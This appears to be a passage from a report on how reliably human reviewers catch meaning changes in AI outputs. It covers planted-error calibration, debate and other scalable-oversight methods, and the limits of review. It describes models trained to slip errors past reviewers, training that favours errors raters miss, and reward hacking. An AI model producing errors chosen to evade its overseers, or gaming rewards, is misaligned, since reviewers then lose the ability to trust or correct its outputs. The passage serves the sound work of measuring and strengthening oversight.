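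When a review of 300 outputs finds no meaning changes, the upper bound on their rate also depends on whether the reviewers flagged anything. A rater with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 would flag about 30 of 300 faithful outputs. If someone checks those flags and confirms none of them, the upper bound of 1.7% holds, provided the check doesn't dismiss real changes. But if the reviewers raised no flags at all, they must have used a much stricter threshold than this rater. With the same d′ of 1.5, a false alarm rate of 0.2% would make a review without flags plausible, but the hit rate would be only about 9% and the upper bound would rise to 11%.

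### Using planted errors to calibrate reviewers

The most direct way to estimate the hit rate in this calculation is to plant errors. Researchers need to plant every kind of change they want raters to catch, because hit rates differ so much between kinds.

Recent tests of AI reviewers of scientific papers illustrate how an average detection rate can hide weak spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one reviewer caught 40.7% of planted errors in astrophysics papers, but only 8.9% of those in citations. People may have different weak spots, but a project won't find them by looking only at an average.

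The number of planted changes also matters, because a small number leaves the hit rate uncertain. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the estimated hit rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 39%. Using 39% raises the upper bound from 1.7% to 2.5%. If they catch only 1 of 20, the true rate could be as low as 0.3%, and 300 clean outputs would set no useful upper bound.

Planting errors frequently gives a precise estimate of raters' detection rate quickly, but the prevalence effect suggests that people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the measured rate could be higher than the rate in normal work. Planting a given kind of error in only 1% of outputs avoids this, but collecting 100 examples would then take 10,000 outputs.

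Evaluators can also use a checker's measured hit rate to estimate the total number of errors from the number found. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker caught 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported in 60 published papers. If the checker also caught 60% of natural mistakes, which is far from certain, those papers would contain about 438. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), on AI judges in biomedicine, cautions that planted errors alone don't establish how common natural errors are.

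Training makes planted errors a worse guide to how often raters catch the model's own errors, because it favours errors that raters miss, and planted errors have not gone through that selection. In the example with summaries, raters would still catch 55% of a planted set that was half obvious and half subtle, even after their hit rate on the model's own errors had fallen to 21%. Measuring obvious and subtle changes separately would fix this example, but only because every subtle change in it is equally hard to catch. In practice, training could favour the least noticeable changes within each kind, and a person inventing test errors might never think of them.

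Tests would be more realistic if the planted errors came from a model trained to get past the reviewers, much like the sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues. Alternatively, a second group could recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers passed, working much more slowly and comparing every claim with the source. Either method would have to be repeated after each round of training, since the old hit rate was measured on the old model's errors.

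### Will people keep up with better models?

Pessimists expect human comparison to fail as models improve, because people will increasingly have to trust systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people had seemed to supervise a model successfully with a simple procedure. They suggest that people mostly answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest. Deferring in this way raises accuracy while the model is usually right, but it provides no check where people most need one. In their own two experiments, they found no overall advantage for simple procedures.

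More elaborate oversight procedures may only delay the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer. Many proposals split a hard question into easier ones that a person can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some of these easier questions will still require judgements on which experts disagree. If those judgements share mistakes, treating them as independent makes the final safety assessment overconfident.

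Others think that structured, assisted and audited review can keep human judgement useful. AISI argues for research aimed at specific weaknesses in human supervision, including bias and limited attention. The experiments offer some support for this view. Training for checkability made solutions easier to judge, debate corrected some false beliefs, and people's errors still differ from those of AI models. Carro and colleagues also cite the first evidence, from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. That result concerns AI judges, not human ones.

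Much of the disagreement is about why people miss errors. Someone who overlooks a change from "may" to "will" can usually see the difference when the two sentences are displayed side by side. A more capable model doesn't make that comparison harder unless it also rewrites everything around the verb. Better procedures should therefore help most when reviewers can read the source and are checking whether the output is faithful to it. They help less when reviewers can't understand the source, or when there is no source and they must judge whether a new claim is true. Pessimists are mainly concerned with these cases, which include research done by AI systems.

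It is unclear how well any of this works in practice. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using such oversight protocols in production.

### Which uses tolerate missed changes

Human raters can miss many errors and still rank systems correctly by average quality, provided that they miss a similar share of each system's errors. This condition is most likely to fail when a developer compares a model before and after training on human judgements, because training changes which errors remain. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a ranking based on human approval would have placed the trained programming model well above the original, although the trained model was correct only slightly more often.

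Certifying that a particular text is faithful leaves much less room for missed changes. Suppose a model translates a 50-sentence drug leaflet and has a 1% chance of changing the meaning of each sentence. The leaflet then has a 39% chance of containing at least one change. If a reviewer catches and corrects 60% of changes, the chance that at least one remains is still 18%. For kinds of changes that reviewers catch only 5% of the time, it is 38%, almost the same as without review.

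An argument that a system is safe because reviewers found no problems needs measurements of how often reviewers catch each kind of change that could do harm. These measurements need to use errors as hard to spot as the ones the system makes. A single missed change can matter, and averaging over many outputs doesn't remove it.
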